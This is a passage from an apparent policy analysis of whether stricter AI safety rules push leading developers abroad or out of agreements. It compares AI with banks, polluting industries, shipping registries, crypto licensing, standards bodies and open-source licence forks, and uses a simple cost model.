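However, the government was restricting who could use the models, and Anthropic was not trying to leave, so the episode can't show whether the government could stop a company that tried to. It also gave American developers a new reason to leave, since they could lose their foreign customers overnight. Anthropic responded politically. Its leaked bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and would bar any other agency from suspending one.

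The Trump administration has been fairly lenient about selling AI chips abroad, which seems to contradict the idea that it would guard them closely. Redwood replies that American chip makers profit from those sales, and that the government can stop future sales if it changes its mind, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left. This explains well why a president might allow chip sales but forbid a developer from moving. But a developer that moved could rent the chips already sold abroad without exporting anything.

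Foreign data centres therefore matter more to the argument as they grow. Redwood says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, but it found no good estimates of where each leading developer's computing takes place. It adds that Saudi Arabia and other countries may build more data centres. A Biden administration rule required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but the government has since rescinded it. A developer with most of its computing abroad would still need American technology to replace its chips, so it could probably keep going for a while but fall behind later.

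Gradual relocation is the hardest case for Redwood. A company could open a research office in one country, train a model in another and later move some of its executives. Each step would look like ordinary expansion, so the government would have to decide which one went too far. Redwood still expects a backlash, and argues that the company would find it very hard to do without American banks and cloud providers.

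But a developer may not need to escape the American government's control. If a law applied only to training runs on American soil, the company could train in a foreign data centre and stay American in every other respect. Lancieri and colleagues describe this kind of evasion in the case of Google Books. Congress could prevent it by applying the law to any model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained. Export controls would then matter only if the developer were willing to give up American customers too.

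Redwood's argument is also limited to developers in the United States. American export controls would not stop a European company from moving to California to escape the AI Act, and the American government might well welcome the move.

### When users leave and developers stay

Even if every leading developer stays where it is, its customers can switch to a foreign model. A start-up in Illinois could simply download the weights of a Chinese model and run them on its own computers. The state could try to apply its law to the Chinese developer, but it would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no offices or assets there.

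Alibaba's open models are already the most widely downloaded, but American safety terms are unlikely to be the reason, since laws such as SB 53 hardly change what ordinary customers can do with American models. The export controls of June 2026 are a more plausible cause of switching. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable had reason to want a supplier whose models the US government couldn't block them from using, although most could also have used another American model.

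This route would put a larger share of AI use outside American safety terms, which matters for dangers such as fraud that don't require the best model. It would not move the frontier, because the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones.

China may also limit foreigners' access to its AI models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. Foreigners could therefore keep the Chinese models they have downloaded and use newer ones online. They might wait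 longer for the weights of future models, or never get them if Beijing decided that a model was too valuable to share.

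## Where did firms in other industries go when rules tightened?

Firms in other industries mostly moved whatever was cheapest to move. Banks expanded their lending in lightly regulated countries, and shipowners registered their ships abroad while running them from the same offices. The strongest banks and shipowners participated fully in these moves. When New York began to license cryptocurrency companies, most of those that left were small, but one of the world's largest exchanges also left. These industries have had strict rules for years or decades, whereas the main AI safety laws are too new for anyone to have seen developers leave gradually.

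### Banks lent more where rules were lighter

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that it falls under the lightest available rules. A bank can do this by setting up a foreign subsidiary, which generally has to follow only the host country's rules.

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, measured how much of this went on. They took banks from 26 mostly rich countries and calculated how fast the banks' foreign claims, such as loans and securities, grew in each of 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. For the strictness of each country's rules, they used three worldwide surveys of regulators. Leaving out the control variables, their main equation is

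growth in claims = α₁ × strictness at home + α₂ × strictness abroad

If banks are escaping strict rules, α₁ should be positive and α₂ negative. The controls include distance, language, income, legal institutions and any lasting differences between countries. Houston and colleagues found the expected signs for nearly every kind of rule, although some estimates for audits and disclosure were only marginally significant. The table shows how the growth rate of claims changed, in percentage points a year, when a rule was one standard deviation stricter (roughly a country's typical distance from the average).

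| Stricter rule | If the banks' home country has it | If the receiving country has it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital that banks must hold against losses | +1.05 | −0.77 |
| Transparency of financial statements | +1.6 | −0.93 |
| Powers of the bank supervisor | +1.29 | −1.15 |

Banks' foreign claims grew by 2.9% a year on average, so an extra 1.05 percentage points is a large increase. If growth stayed that much higher for ten years, claims would end up about 11% larger than otherwise, which is a steady shift abroad but far short of a mass departure.

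Lax rules alone attracted little money. Banks responded to them much more strongly when the receiving country was developed and protected property well, because they wanted lighter supervision where they could still expect to get their money back. In a simpler analysis of only inflows, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' legal rights went with 6 points of extra growth in inflows, about five times the effect of looser transparency rules.

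Strong banks did this more than weak ones. Houston and colleagues also looked at where 301 banks, each with assets above $25 billion, had subsidiaries. The larger and more profitable banks expanded abroad more, as one would expect whatever the rules. Dividing the banks into four groups by size and profit gives a better comparison. In three of the groups, banks from strict countries had more foreign subsidiaries than banks from lenient ones. The exception was the smaller, less profitable banks, which perhaps could not afford to take advantage of the difference in rules.

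But these banks kept their headquarters in their home countries. The data track banks by nationality, so they show an American bank growing in London but would not identify one that moved its headquarters to escape American rules.

The cause is also somewhat uncertain, because countries may change their rules in response to flows of money. To address this, Houston and colleagues predicted each country's rules from factors such as its latitude, ethnic divisions and years of independence, and found that the predicted rules still explained the flows. This method works only if these factors don't affect bank lending in some other way, which is hard to be sure of for something as broad as latitude.

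Later work points in the same direction. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, studied 916 deals between 1995 and 2012 in which a bank bought a majority stake in a foreign bank. The buyers tended to come from more strongly regulated countries than the banks they bought. Karolyi and Taboada concluded that not all regulatory arbitrage may be a cause for concern. Such a purchase could, for instance, put a weak bank under better management. Evidence from after the financial crisis is thinner. Ichiue notes in a presentation that the main studies of arbitrage in bank lending use data ending in 2007 or 2008, and that foreign bank claims were sluggish for a long time afterwards.

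A bank can divide its business by country more easily than an AI developer can. Its loans in Poland and Portugal are separate assets that different subsidiaries can hold, whereas a leading developer sells the same very expensive model everywhere. Banks can also move money across a border in seconds, while a large data centre takes years to build.

### The dirtiest factories were often the hardest to move

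Economists have argued since the 1970s about pollution havens, places with weak environmental rules that attract dirty industry from stricter ones. Early studies found hardly any effect, and *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, by Levinson and Taylor, is one attempt to explain why. One difficulty is that if strict rules drive out an industry's dirtiest plants, the remaining plants may spend less on pollution control on average, so the industry looks lightly regulated in the data.

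*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2003; final version 2005) tested several other explanations using data on American imports and American industries' spending on pollution control. In most industries this spending was a small part of total costs and had no relationship with trade. The industries that spent the most were also the least mobile. A cement works shows why high spending and immobility might go together. It pollutes heavily, but it is expensive to build, and cement is so heavy and cheap that it is rarely worth shipping far.

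An average over all industries therefore combines many that have little reason to move with a few that have a reason but can't. When Ederington and colleagues looked separately at dirty industries that could move easily, they found that higher pollution costs led to significantly more imports. They also found a significant effect on imports from developing countries. They note that most trade is between industrialised economies, where environmental rules affect trade less, so studies of total trade would tend to miss this effect too.

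More recent reviews accept that the effect exists. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies of American trade, including this one, that all found stricter American policy increased net imports. It also points out that the studies don't consider how American policy affects production or pollution abroad. This gap matters because imports can rise without any American company moving. A foreign rival may instead sell more, as it would if AI users switched to a foreign model.

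The effect does not amount to a mass migration of dirty industry either. American manufacturing shifted towards cleaner products over several decades, but so did imports, according to NBER's *Does the U.S. Outsource Polluting Industries?* (2005), a summary of another paper by the same three economists. If American manufacturing had become cleaner because Americans were sending their dirty industries abroad and buying back the output, imports should have become dirtier.

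Research within the United States suggests that stricter rules affect where firms build new plants. Under the Clean Air Act, the government classifies each county by whether its air meets federal standards, and new sources of pollution face stricter requirements in the counties that fail. Later studies comparing counties typically found that the strict ones attracted fewer new polluting plants. An existing factory can stay open for decades while its owner builds the next one elsewhere. If AI developers behaved similarly, the first sign would be new data centres and research offices opening elsewhere, long before any developer moved its headquarters.

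None of these studies ranks companies by strength, so they can't show whether the best manufacturers left first. They do show that the companies with the most to gain from moving may not be able to move. Like the cement works, leading AI developers need huge amounts of specialised equipment and electricity, but their product, unlike cement, costs almost nothing to deliver across a border. A manufacturer can also usually install a filter and carry on, whereas an AI developer loses time to a safety review and can't recover it by spending money.

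### Shipowners changed flags, and inspectors met them in port

A merchant ship has the nationality of the country where its owner registers it, and that country is mainly responsible for enforcing safety and labour rules on board. Some countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions. Critics call the flags of these countries "flags of convenience". An owner in Athens can register a ship in Liberia, hire a crew from the Philippines and carry cargo between China and Brazil.

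Most of the global merchant fleet sails under open flags. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the ten largest open registries at 1.30 billion deadweight tons of carrying capacity. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) gives figures for the start of 2026.

| Registry | Capacity (million deadweight tons) | Share of the world fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 18% |
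| Panama | 350 | 14% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 13% |

Most of the owners are based in other countries. Greeks own more shipping capacity than anyone else, about 397 million tons, yet ISL counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag. The ships that left their national flags therefore include much of the fleet of the world's largest shipowning country. Their owners gave up very little, because a ship can change flags and keep the same owner, routes and customers.

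These counts don't measure how many ships moved because of strict safety rules. Owners also register abroad to save on taxes and wages, and some who do may have no objection to the safety rules.

For a long time the obvious danger was that ship registries would compete by neglecting safety, but port inspections reduced the reward for doing so. In 1982 European maritime authorities began coordinating their inspections of foreign ships under an agreement known as the Paris Memorandum. Inspectors check ships against international conventions whatever flag they fly, and can detain a ship until its owner fixes serious faults. The authorities also publish each flag's record and inspect ships from badly performing flags more often. Detention can cost the owner of a large ship tens of thousands of dollars a day, so using a flag with a bad record now costs money. A registry that wants to attract good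 shipowners therefore has to keep the worst ships out.

The five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) now score well in an industry table, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). Each has at most one negative mark on 19 criteria, which include inspection records and the ratification of international conventions. The table comes from the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, and it doesn't directly compare accident rates. It also can't separate the effect of port inspections from everything else that changed over four decades. Still, clearly not every owner wants the laxest flag. ISL reports that Malta's registry recently grew by 7.6%, faster than Liberia's, although Malta has to apply EU maritime law as a member state.

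Respectable shipping companies moved to open registries decades ago, and marginal ones are now moving again, taking ships that can't pass inspection further out of regulators' reach. *UNCTAD*, a summary of the UN agency's shipping review, describes a surge in "flag-hopping", or changing registries repeatedly, amid sanctions and tighter regulation. It also describes a surge in the "shadow fleet", which consists largely of ageing, obscurely owned tankers that carry sanctioned oil. Some ships claim a nationality that no country has given them, and UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) reports that governments are drafting guidelines on registration partly to deal with such fraud.

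Port inspection works because a ship has to come into port. A regulator can similarly test a model that a company runs for customers and block the company's sales if the model fails, but a downloaded open-weight model doesn't pass through any such checkpoint. Ship inspectors also have agreed international standards to check against, down to the number of lifejackets, while no comparable checklist exists for whether an AI model is safe.

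### The exchanges that left New York

New York's BitLicense, which took effect in 2015, required companies that held customers' digital currency or exchanged it for dollars to get a licence from the state's financial regulator. It was mainly a consumer protection rule. Existing companies had 45 days to apply or stop serving New Yorkers.

Roberts (2015), in *Behind the "exodus" of bitcoin startups from New York*, found that at least ten companies had left by the August deadline, including Bitfinex, Kraken, Poloniex and LocalBitcoins. ShapeShift had left earlier. For most, leaving meant blocking customers in New York, though a few had offices there to move. Another 22 companies applied for a licence. Roberts judged that most of the best-funded companies stayed, including Coinbase, Circle and itBit. CFO also reported that well-capitalised exchanges applied while smaller businesses gave up.

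Bitfinex is the exception. Finance Magnates' *Bitfinex, Kraken Latest to Pull out of NY* (2015) called the Hong Kong company the world's largest exchange by dollar volume, and SiliconANGLE (2015) quoted an index that gave it 39% of all bitcoin trading. The companies with the most money from investors mostly stayed, but the largest by trading volume left. Someone counting AI departures would also have to choose whether to measure a developer's strength by its revenue, its number of users or the capability of its best model.

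The application fee was only $5,000, but one exchange told Roberts that it had spent nearly $50,000 on applying, and another put its costs at about $100,000. Fixed costs like these fall hardest on small companies. Critics also objected that a company needed new approval for every new service, which is a heavier burden for companies that launch many.

Kraken, which gave the clearest explanation for leaving, said that complying would cost more than the New York market was worth. The decision was easier for Kraken than for most because it did not let Americans trade in dollars anyway. Coinsetter, a smaller exchange, disliked the rules but stayed. Its chief executive wanted to avoid the legal risk and thought a licence might help reassure customers.

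The regulator then took years to decide. Fortune's *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016) reported that licensing had stalled after the agency's head left, and that rival centres were catching up. By May 2018 only four companies had a BitLicense, according to Wieczner (2018), and the head of ShapeShift called the system "an absolute failure". Companies that had applied on time could keep operating while they waited, so the delay hurt newcomers more. Some of the damage to New York therefore came from slow administration, which the state could have fixed without weakening customer protections.

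### Europe's crypto rules and Binance

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) is a larger test. Since 1 July 2026, a crypto company has needed a licence from one EU country to serve customers in any of them. Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit the market* (2026) reported that fewer than one in five of the bloc's 1,200 or more registered companies had a licence in May. Ecovis' *MiCA Transitional Period Has Ended* (2026) counted 244 licensed companies by the deadline across the EU and its neighbours in the European Economic Area. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected about three quarters of the previously registered companies to lose their status, and wrote that stronger companies were getting licences while smaller or less prepared ones left.

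Many of these companies barely existed, so this was less of a mass departure than it sounds. The Czech National Bank's *MiCA* (2026) reports that the bank received more applications than any other EU regulator. It assessed 251 and approved 11. Many applicants had no verifiable track record or gave a virtual address, and a significant share of the applications lacked essential documents. Losing such companies may have been one of the main benefits of the law. Losing an honest small company that could not afford to comply is a real loss, but the totals don't separate the two kinds of company.

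Binance, the largest exchange in the world, also failed to get a licence. It applied in Greece and withdrew its application in June 2026. Wee and Chatterjee, in *Binance maintains commitment to EU, seeking more licences in Asia*, report that its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the application was compliant and the delay had surprised the company. The Greek regulator had declined to comment on the application, so only Binance's account is public. Binance had earlier warned that licensing delays risked pushing activity outside the EU, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext (2026).

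That warning resembles the ones from AI companies, but Binance wanted to stay in the EU. It planned to apply in another member country and was still talking to regulators in July. Moving its base outside the bloc would not have helped much, because a foreign company without a licence may generally serve Europeans only if they approach it first. *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, included a reminder about companies established outside the EU. By October regulators were asking Binance about unlicensed business in Europe, according to Euronews' *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (2026). If Binance did carry on without permission, the strongest firm in the industry defected from the rules without leaving the EU market.

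Binance's second attempt also shows how a firm can choose its regulator within a single market. One licence is valid throughout the EU, so a company needs to persuade only the most willing national regulator. The AI Act leaves less room for this because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Crypto is also a poor guide to AI because an exchange can't lawfully operate without a BitLicense or a MiCA licence, while California's SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models let a developer release a model without first getting a licence. Regulators had kept out some of the companies that disappeared from the European crypto market.

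### Rules that follow the place and rules that follow the customer

Environmental law usually applies where the factory is, and a shipping registry's rules apply to the ships registered there. A company can escape these rules by moving the factory or registering the ship elsewhere, and can still sell to the same customers. The BitLicense and MiCA apply based on where the customer is, so an exchange can escape them only by giving up those customers.

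This difference can reverse the order in which companies leave. In the participation model described earlier, a company with capability k bears a burden of F·s + d·s·k^a under the terms, and leaving costs it everything it earns in the market, m·k. If the terms apply only to a place, leaving costs it just the price of relocating, R. It then leaves when

F·s + d·s·k^a > R

The table uses the earlier numbers (m = 10, F = 4, d = 1, a = 1 and a strictness of 2) and adds a relocation cost of 20.

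| Capability | Burden | Earnings in the market | Leaves if the rule follows the place? | Leaves if it follows the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | No | No (breaks even) |
| 5 | 18 | 50 | No | No |
| 9 | 26 | 90 | Yes | No |

When a rule's application depends on where a company is located, the strongest company will be the first to relocate, as long as relocation costs every company the same and the rule's burden rises with capability. The weakest company left first in the earlier example with the same exponent, where leaving meant losing the market.

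This helps explain why the banks that expanded most under lighter rules were strong ones, and why even the largest shipowners use open registries. Changing a ship's flag costs so little that almost any saving makes it worthwhile. In other industries, though, moving can cost larger companies more. A cement company with twenty plants would pay far more to move than one with a single plant, and a leading AI developer has more computing equipment to replace than a small rival. For American developers, the government's power to block a move could raise R further.

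When a rule applies based on where customers are, a company's need for that market matters more than its overall strength. Bitfinex was huge, but it was based in Hong Kong and could do without customers in New York. Binance could have left Europe in the same way, but it kept looking for a country there that would license it. A leading AI developer with most of its revenue abroad might find it easy to leave a single American state but very hard to leave the United States or the EU.

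Skilled staff are the hardest factor to judge from these cases because none of the studies measures their effect on a company's decision to move, though Teng mentioned Greece's labour force as a reason for basing Binance's European business there. A shipping company can put a vessel under a new flag without relocating its office staff, but an AI developer that moved abroad would have to persuade its researchers to come too, and its rivals at home could hire the ones who refused.

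## What happened when standards bodies and software projects tightened their terms?

Strong contributors often refused the new terms, and many did so without giving up what they had built. When the organisation behind Wi-Fi limited what patent owners could demand, several large owners withheld the promises it asked for. When three software companies restricted their programs, rivals and customers kept developing the last unrestricted version. Those terms were about money, while ethical terms in software licences mostly failed at an earlier stage because few people adopted them.

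### The IEEE's patent policy

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, sets the technical standards for Wi-Fi. A standard-essential patent covers an invention that any product built to the standard must use. Once millions of devices depend on the standard, the patent's owner can demand far more than the invention would have earned when engineers could still choose an alternative.

To prevent this, the IEEE asks patent owners for a letter of assurance, in which they promise to license the patent to everyone either free or at a reasonable rate. An owner can also refuse by sending a "negative" letter. The IEEE does not judge whether an owner's terms are reasonable, as Stanley and Stephens (2025) note in the Wi-Fi group's register of letters.

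In March 2015 the IEEE made the promise more demanding:

- Owners could not seek a court order blocking a product unless its maker refused to take part in a case, or to accept the result, after a first appeal.
- A reasonable royalty should reflect the invention's value to the smallest saleable component that uses it. One per cent of a $500 phone is $5, but one per cent of a $5 Wi-Fi chip is 5 cents.
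- Owners should not justify a royalty by pointing to earlier licences that they had obtained by threatening to block someone's product.
- Any maker of a compliant product could claim the benefit of the promise, according to a tutorial by the IEEE (2015).

The policy was milder than this list may suggest. It set no maximum royalty and left existing letters unchanged. It recommended the factors for setting royalties but did not make them compulsory, according to Essential Patent Blog's *U.S. Dept. of Justice issues business review letter giving green light* (2015). The IEEE wanted to reduce patent litigation, and the Justice Department's antitrust division reviewed the policy favourably.

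Some of the largest patent owners objected anyway. *IEEE Patent Policy Changes Seek To Put Brakes On Surging Litigation* (IP-Watch, 2016) reports that seven companies, including Qualcomm, Ericsson and Siemens, challenged the IEEE's accreditation with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). In *Why We Disagree with the IEEE's Patent Policy* (Merritt, 2015), the head of InterDigital, a wireless technology developer, announced that the company would stop submitting the IEEE's letters and offer its own assurances case by case. A critic of the policy, writing on the legal commentary site JD Supra, reported that Ericsson, Nokia, Orange and Panasonic were among those that filed negative letters.

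The Justice Department had become more critical by 2020. In a letter quoted in Sisvel's *IEEE 2015 IPR Policy*, it said that 77% of the Wi-Fi letters between January 2016 and June 2019 were negative. That count leaves out owners who were content to rely on letters accepted before 2015, because they did not have to file new ones. It also gives every letter the same weight, however important the patents.

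### Did Wi-Fi suffer?

In 2019 ANSI declined to approve two Wi-Fi amendments as American national standards, but work on Wi-Fi continued. The IEEE completed the Wi-Fi 6 standard while the 2015 policy was in force, and JD Supra's *Is this what awaits?*, also by a critic, acknowledges that amendments kept passing through the International Organization for Standardization. The companies that used the standard may have been hurt more, since patent owners who had promised nothing under the new policy were freer to sue them.

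Many who have judged the policy have a financial interest in it. InterDigital and Sisvel license patents, so they benefit from higher royalties. By contrast, a column in Competition Policy International (2023) credits the 2015 policy with successful standards development. Neither view shows whether the policy weakened Wi-Fi. A better test would compare the quality and speed of technical proposals before and after 2015 with those at a similar body that did not change its rules.

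The IEEE's revised policy took effect in January 2023. The IEEE said it wanted to improve clarity and offer "more options for stakeholders". Comparative Patent Remedies' *IEEE Amends Its Patent Policy, Effective January 1* (2022) calls the revision a partial retreat. Patent owners still could not seek to block products from companies willing to take a licence, but the IEEE dropped the requirement to wait for an appeal and relaxed the guidance on components. IPWatchdog's *IEEE IPR Rule Changes Fuel the Wi-Fi 6 Litigation Fire (Part 2)* (2023) describes the changes as friendly to patent owners, while Competition Policy International's column considers them minor in substance.

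The companies that refused included some of the strongest developers of wireless technology. But how they make money also matters, because the policy hurts companies that earn royalties and helps those that mostly pay them. KPN, a Dutch telephone company that is not a leader in Wi-Fi research, also filed a negative letter. Refusing was also easy, since the IEEE's procedure allowed it.

### Do the strongest sponsors choose the friendliest bodies?

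A company with a new technology can often choose which standards body to take it to. Lerner and Tirole analysed that choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (2006). In the basic model, a technology is worth this much to its users:

U = a + b + c

Here a is the technology's appeal that everybody can see, b is its hidden quality, which only the standards body discovers, and c is the value of any concessions by the company, such as free licences. Users adopt the technology if the body endorses it and they then expect U to be at least zero. A body that cares mainly about users endorses fewer technologies than one that cares about the company's profits, so its endorsement is more convincing.

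Suppose b is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. If a is −0.25, users need to expect b to average at least 0.25, and an endorsement from a body that rejects the worst quarter of technologies is enough. If a is −0.75, the company needs a body that rejects the worst three quarters, or the worst half if it also offers a concession worth 0.25. The company with the more attractive technology can therefore choose a friendlier body and concede less.

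Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested this on nearly 60 bodies, mostly in computing and telecommunications. They scored each body from 0 to 4 on how friendly it was to the companies that bring technologies to it, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority, and having been founded after 1995. They used each body's licensing rules and its procedure for settling disputes to score the concessions it demanded.

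Friendlier bodies tended to demand less, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 for friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the others. Friendlier bodies also tended to work in fields with more mature standards, which Chiao and colleagues used as a rough sign of attractive technology.

This supports the idea that strong contributors can get easier terms, but it doesn't show them leaving when terms tighten. The data describe the bodies' rules in October 2002 and don't follow companies from one body to another. They also omit bodies that had already failed, including any that collapsed because their rules became so strict that every important company left.

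The prediction also depends on having many bodies to choose from. The average body in the sample had about 14 others in its technical field, and the link between friendliness and concessions was weaker where there were fewer. Chiao and colleagues show that it can even reverse when the choice is limited, because a strict body may ask for little in order to attract strong technologies. AI developers have few comparable bodies to choose from. The leading ones also accepted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, although a strong developer should have the least need for a strict endorsement. (The model leaves out the code's legal benefits.)

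### Three programs and their forks

Contributors to open-source software can fork it, so a company that dislikes new terms can keep developing the old version.

Elasticsearch searches large collections of data, Terraform sets up computing infrastructure, and Redis stores data in memory for fast access. The company that owned each one replaced its open-source licence with a more restrictive one. The table draws on the case studies in Foster (2024), *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, and includes later changes.

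| Program | New licence | Fork | Who led the fork | Did the owner relent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Server Side Public License (SSPL) or Elastic License, February 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | Amazon | Yes, in August 2024 |
| Terraform | Business Source License, August 2023 | OpenTofu, September 2023 | Spacelift, env0, Scalr and other users | No |
| Redis | SSPL or Redis Source Available License, March 2024 | Valkey, March 2024 | Existing contributors, with support from Amazon, Google and others | Yes, in May 2025 |

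The restrictions were commercial. The SSPL requires a company that sells the program as an online service to publish the code for the whole service, which big cloud companies are unwilling to do. Elastic and Redis complained that such companies profited from their work. Terraform's new licence bars people from offering the program to others in competition with its owner's paid products. Even Spacelift, a competitor, acknowledges in *Terraform License Change (BUSL/BSL)* that most users could carry on as before.

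Amazon and Google are among the world's most capable software companies, so two of these forks fit the prediction that strong companies leave first. OpenTofu fits less well, because more than half of the code added in its first year came from Spacelift, a much smaller company than Amazon. The leaders of all three forks had businesses that the new terms threatened.

Forks like these are also unusual. In *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, Foster (2026) counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to non-open-source licences since 2018, but only five lasting forks, all resulting from decisions by three companies. Foster also notes that the trend began with the database MongoDB, whose 2018 licence change did not lead to a fork. Looking only at the three best-known cases would therefore overstate how often a stricter licence causes a split.

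### Who moved to the forks?

Redis lost nearly all its important outside contributors after it tightened its terms. In the year before the change, twelve people from other companies each made at least five changes to the code, and together they made 54% of all changes. Redis's own staff made 28%. In the six months after it, no outsider made five or more. Of the 29 people who made at least five changes to Valkey in its first six months, 18 had previously worked on Redis.

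Elasticsearch and Terraform had few outside contributors to lose. Elastic's employees wrote about 95% of the new code both before and after the license change. Amazon had to build most of its OpenSearch team, and none of OpenTofu's 31 main contributors had worked on Terraform before. A fork can evidently survive without the original developers, at least when companies are willing to pay for new ones.

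*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) examined four projects, including Terraform and MongoDB, and found that core outside contributors did not leave in large numbers. Activity mostly stayed stable or fell slightly. Redis is the exception because outsiders were doing so much of the work.

Valkey has kept its momentum. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that its developers had made slightly more changes than Redis's in nearly every month since the fork. (RedMonk is an analyst firm whose customers include Amazon and Google, but the underlying record of changes is public.)

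Users moved much less than contributors. The *Django Developers Survey 2026* (Django Software Foundation, 2026) found that 53% of about 3,500 users of the Django web framework used Redis for temporary storage, while 7% used Valkey. In a broader survey by Stack Overflow (2025), 23.5% of developers wanted to work with Redis and 4.9% with Valkey. Some people who rent the software from a cloud company may not know which version they use, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *OpenTofu vs. Terraform* (Massow, 2026) reports that OpenTofu had 9.8 million downloads by March 2026, although automated systems can download the same program many times.

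Elastic and Redis eventually offered the AGPL alongside their restrictive licences. The AGPL is an open-source licence that requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to share the modified code with its users. The forks may have encouraged the change. According to heise online's *Redis*, however, Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said that the restrictive licence had served its purpose, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own version.

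A software company that wants rivals to stop profiting from its work can count their departure as a success, so it might reasonably accept a fork. A safety term, however, fails if the people it was meant to restrain leave and keep using the same technology without being bound by it, so whoever writes the term should try to prevent a fork.

### "Good, not Evil"

Ethical licences are closer to safety terms. In 2002 Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON format for exchanging data, released software for it under a permissive licence with one extra sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Company lawyers could not say exactly what this sentence prohibited.

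Debian, a free operating system, treated software under this licence as non-free. The developers of the programming language PHP replaced their JSON code, partly because of the clause. In 2016, the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from including code under the licence. Anyone was free to use the JSON format itself, so programmers could write a substitute without copying Crockford's code.

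In 2019 the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which prohibits uses that violate human rights and refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Open Source Initiative said the licence was not open source, and few well-known projects adopted it.

Most licensed projects use permissive licences instead. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (2026) examined more than 131 million projects and found that 83% had no formal licence. The MIT licence, which is permissive, accounted for 65% of the rest, so all other licences together, including every ethical one, covered about 6% of projects.

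None of this shows capable developers leaving because somebody tightened an ethical term. Crockford's clause was in his licence from the start, and most projects never adopted the Hippocratic License. The objections were mainly to legal uncertainty and to the principle of restricting use, and there is little sign that anyone wanted to do what the licences prohibited. Behavioural-use licences for AI models have spread further, perhaps because a popular model is harder to replace than a small piece of JSON code.

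### Is an AI model as cheap to fork?

The new software licences applied only to later versions. Amazon started OpenSearch from Elasticsearch 7.10.2, which was still under Apache 2.0, and Valkey's developers started from Redis 7.2.4. Both groups had the complete source code, so they could fix faults or add features without rebuilding the rest. Users could switch to Valkey without rewriting much of their own software.

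Staff were the main expense, and a fork did not need many. Even if OpenTofu's 31 main contributors had all worked on it full time for a year at $300,000 each, the total would have been $9.3 million. Attracting enough support is harder. RedMonk argues that most forks fail partly because they don't gain enough participants quickly. Valkey avoided this by announcing its backers, including Amazon, Google and Oracle, within eight days.

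Copying an open-weight AI model is just as easy, and a permissive licence lets people keep using the version they have. But the weights usually come without the full training data, and anyone who copies them still needs the computing power to train a successor. Although modifying a model is cheap, keeping up with the frontier is expensive because the biggest improvements often require a large new training run.

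Most people who fork a model therefore depend on its original developer, or a competitor, to release a better one. If the developer puts stricter terms on its next model, people with forks can keep the old one but will gradually fall behind. This is less of a problem for software forks, because a few dozen programmers can keep adding to the old code.

A rich company could still afford to fork an AI model. Alibaba and Moonshot now ask large companies that sell access to their flagship models to negotiate separate terms, much as Elastic and Redis tried to make cloud companies pay. A cloud company that refused could take an earlier model under a permissive licence and train it further on its own computers. It would have the money and customers that made Amazon's fork of Elasticsearch possible, but each new generation of the model would cost far more.

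The cost of staying competitive does less to prevent misuse. A criminal who has downloaded a model that can find security flaws doesn't need next year's version to attack systems that are still vulnerable. A leading developer that abandons its safety commitment doesn't need to fork anything, because it already has the weights, training data and staff to build the next model.

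## Which rules keep the strongest developers inside?

Strict terms are most likely to keep the strongest developers inside if they apply to anyone who sells in a large market and bind close rivals at the same time. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its terms became much stricter while its membership grew to include every country. But it had advantages that AI lacks, and no similar treaty could recall a model whose weights are already public.

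In the earlier participation model, when the cost of delay grew with the square of capability (a = 2), doubling the strictness to 2 drove out the strongest developer, because staying cost it 170 and leaving cost it only 90. A rule that keeps this developer inside has to close that gap of 80. The table shows how three changes would affect the developer.

| Change at a strictness of 2 | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Does it stay? |
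|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 90 | No |
| The terms cover a larger market (m rises from 10 to 19) | 170 | 171 | Yes |
| Rivals have to wait too (d falls from 1 to 0.5) | 89 | 90 | Yes |
| Outsiders pay a fixed penalty of 10 | 170 | 100 | No |

The fixed penalty would keep the middle developer, which falls short by only 8. Keeping the strongest would take a penalty of 80, so the penalty has to grow with a developer's capability to keep the developers that matter most.

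### Duties that come with the customers

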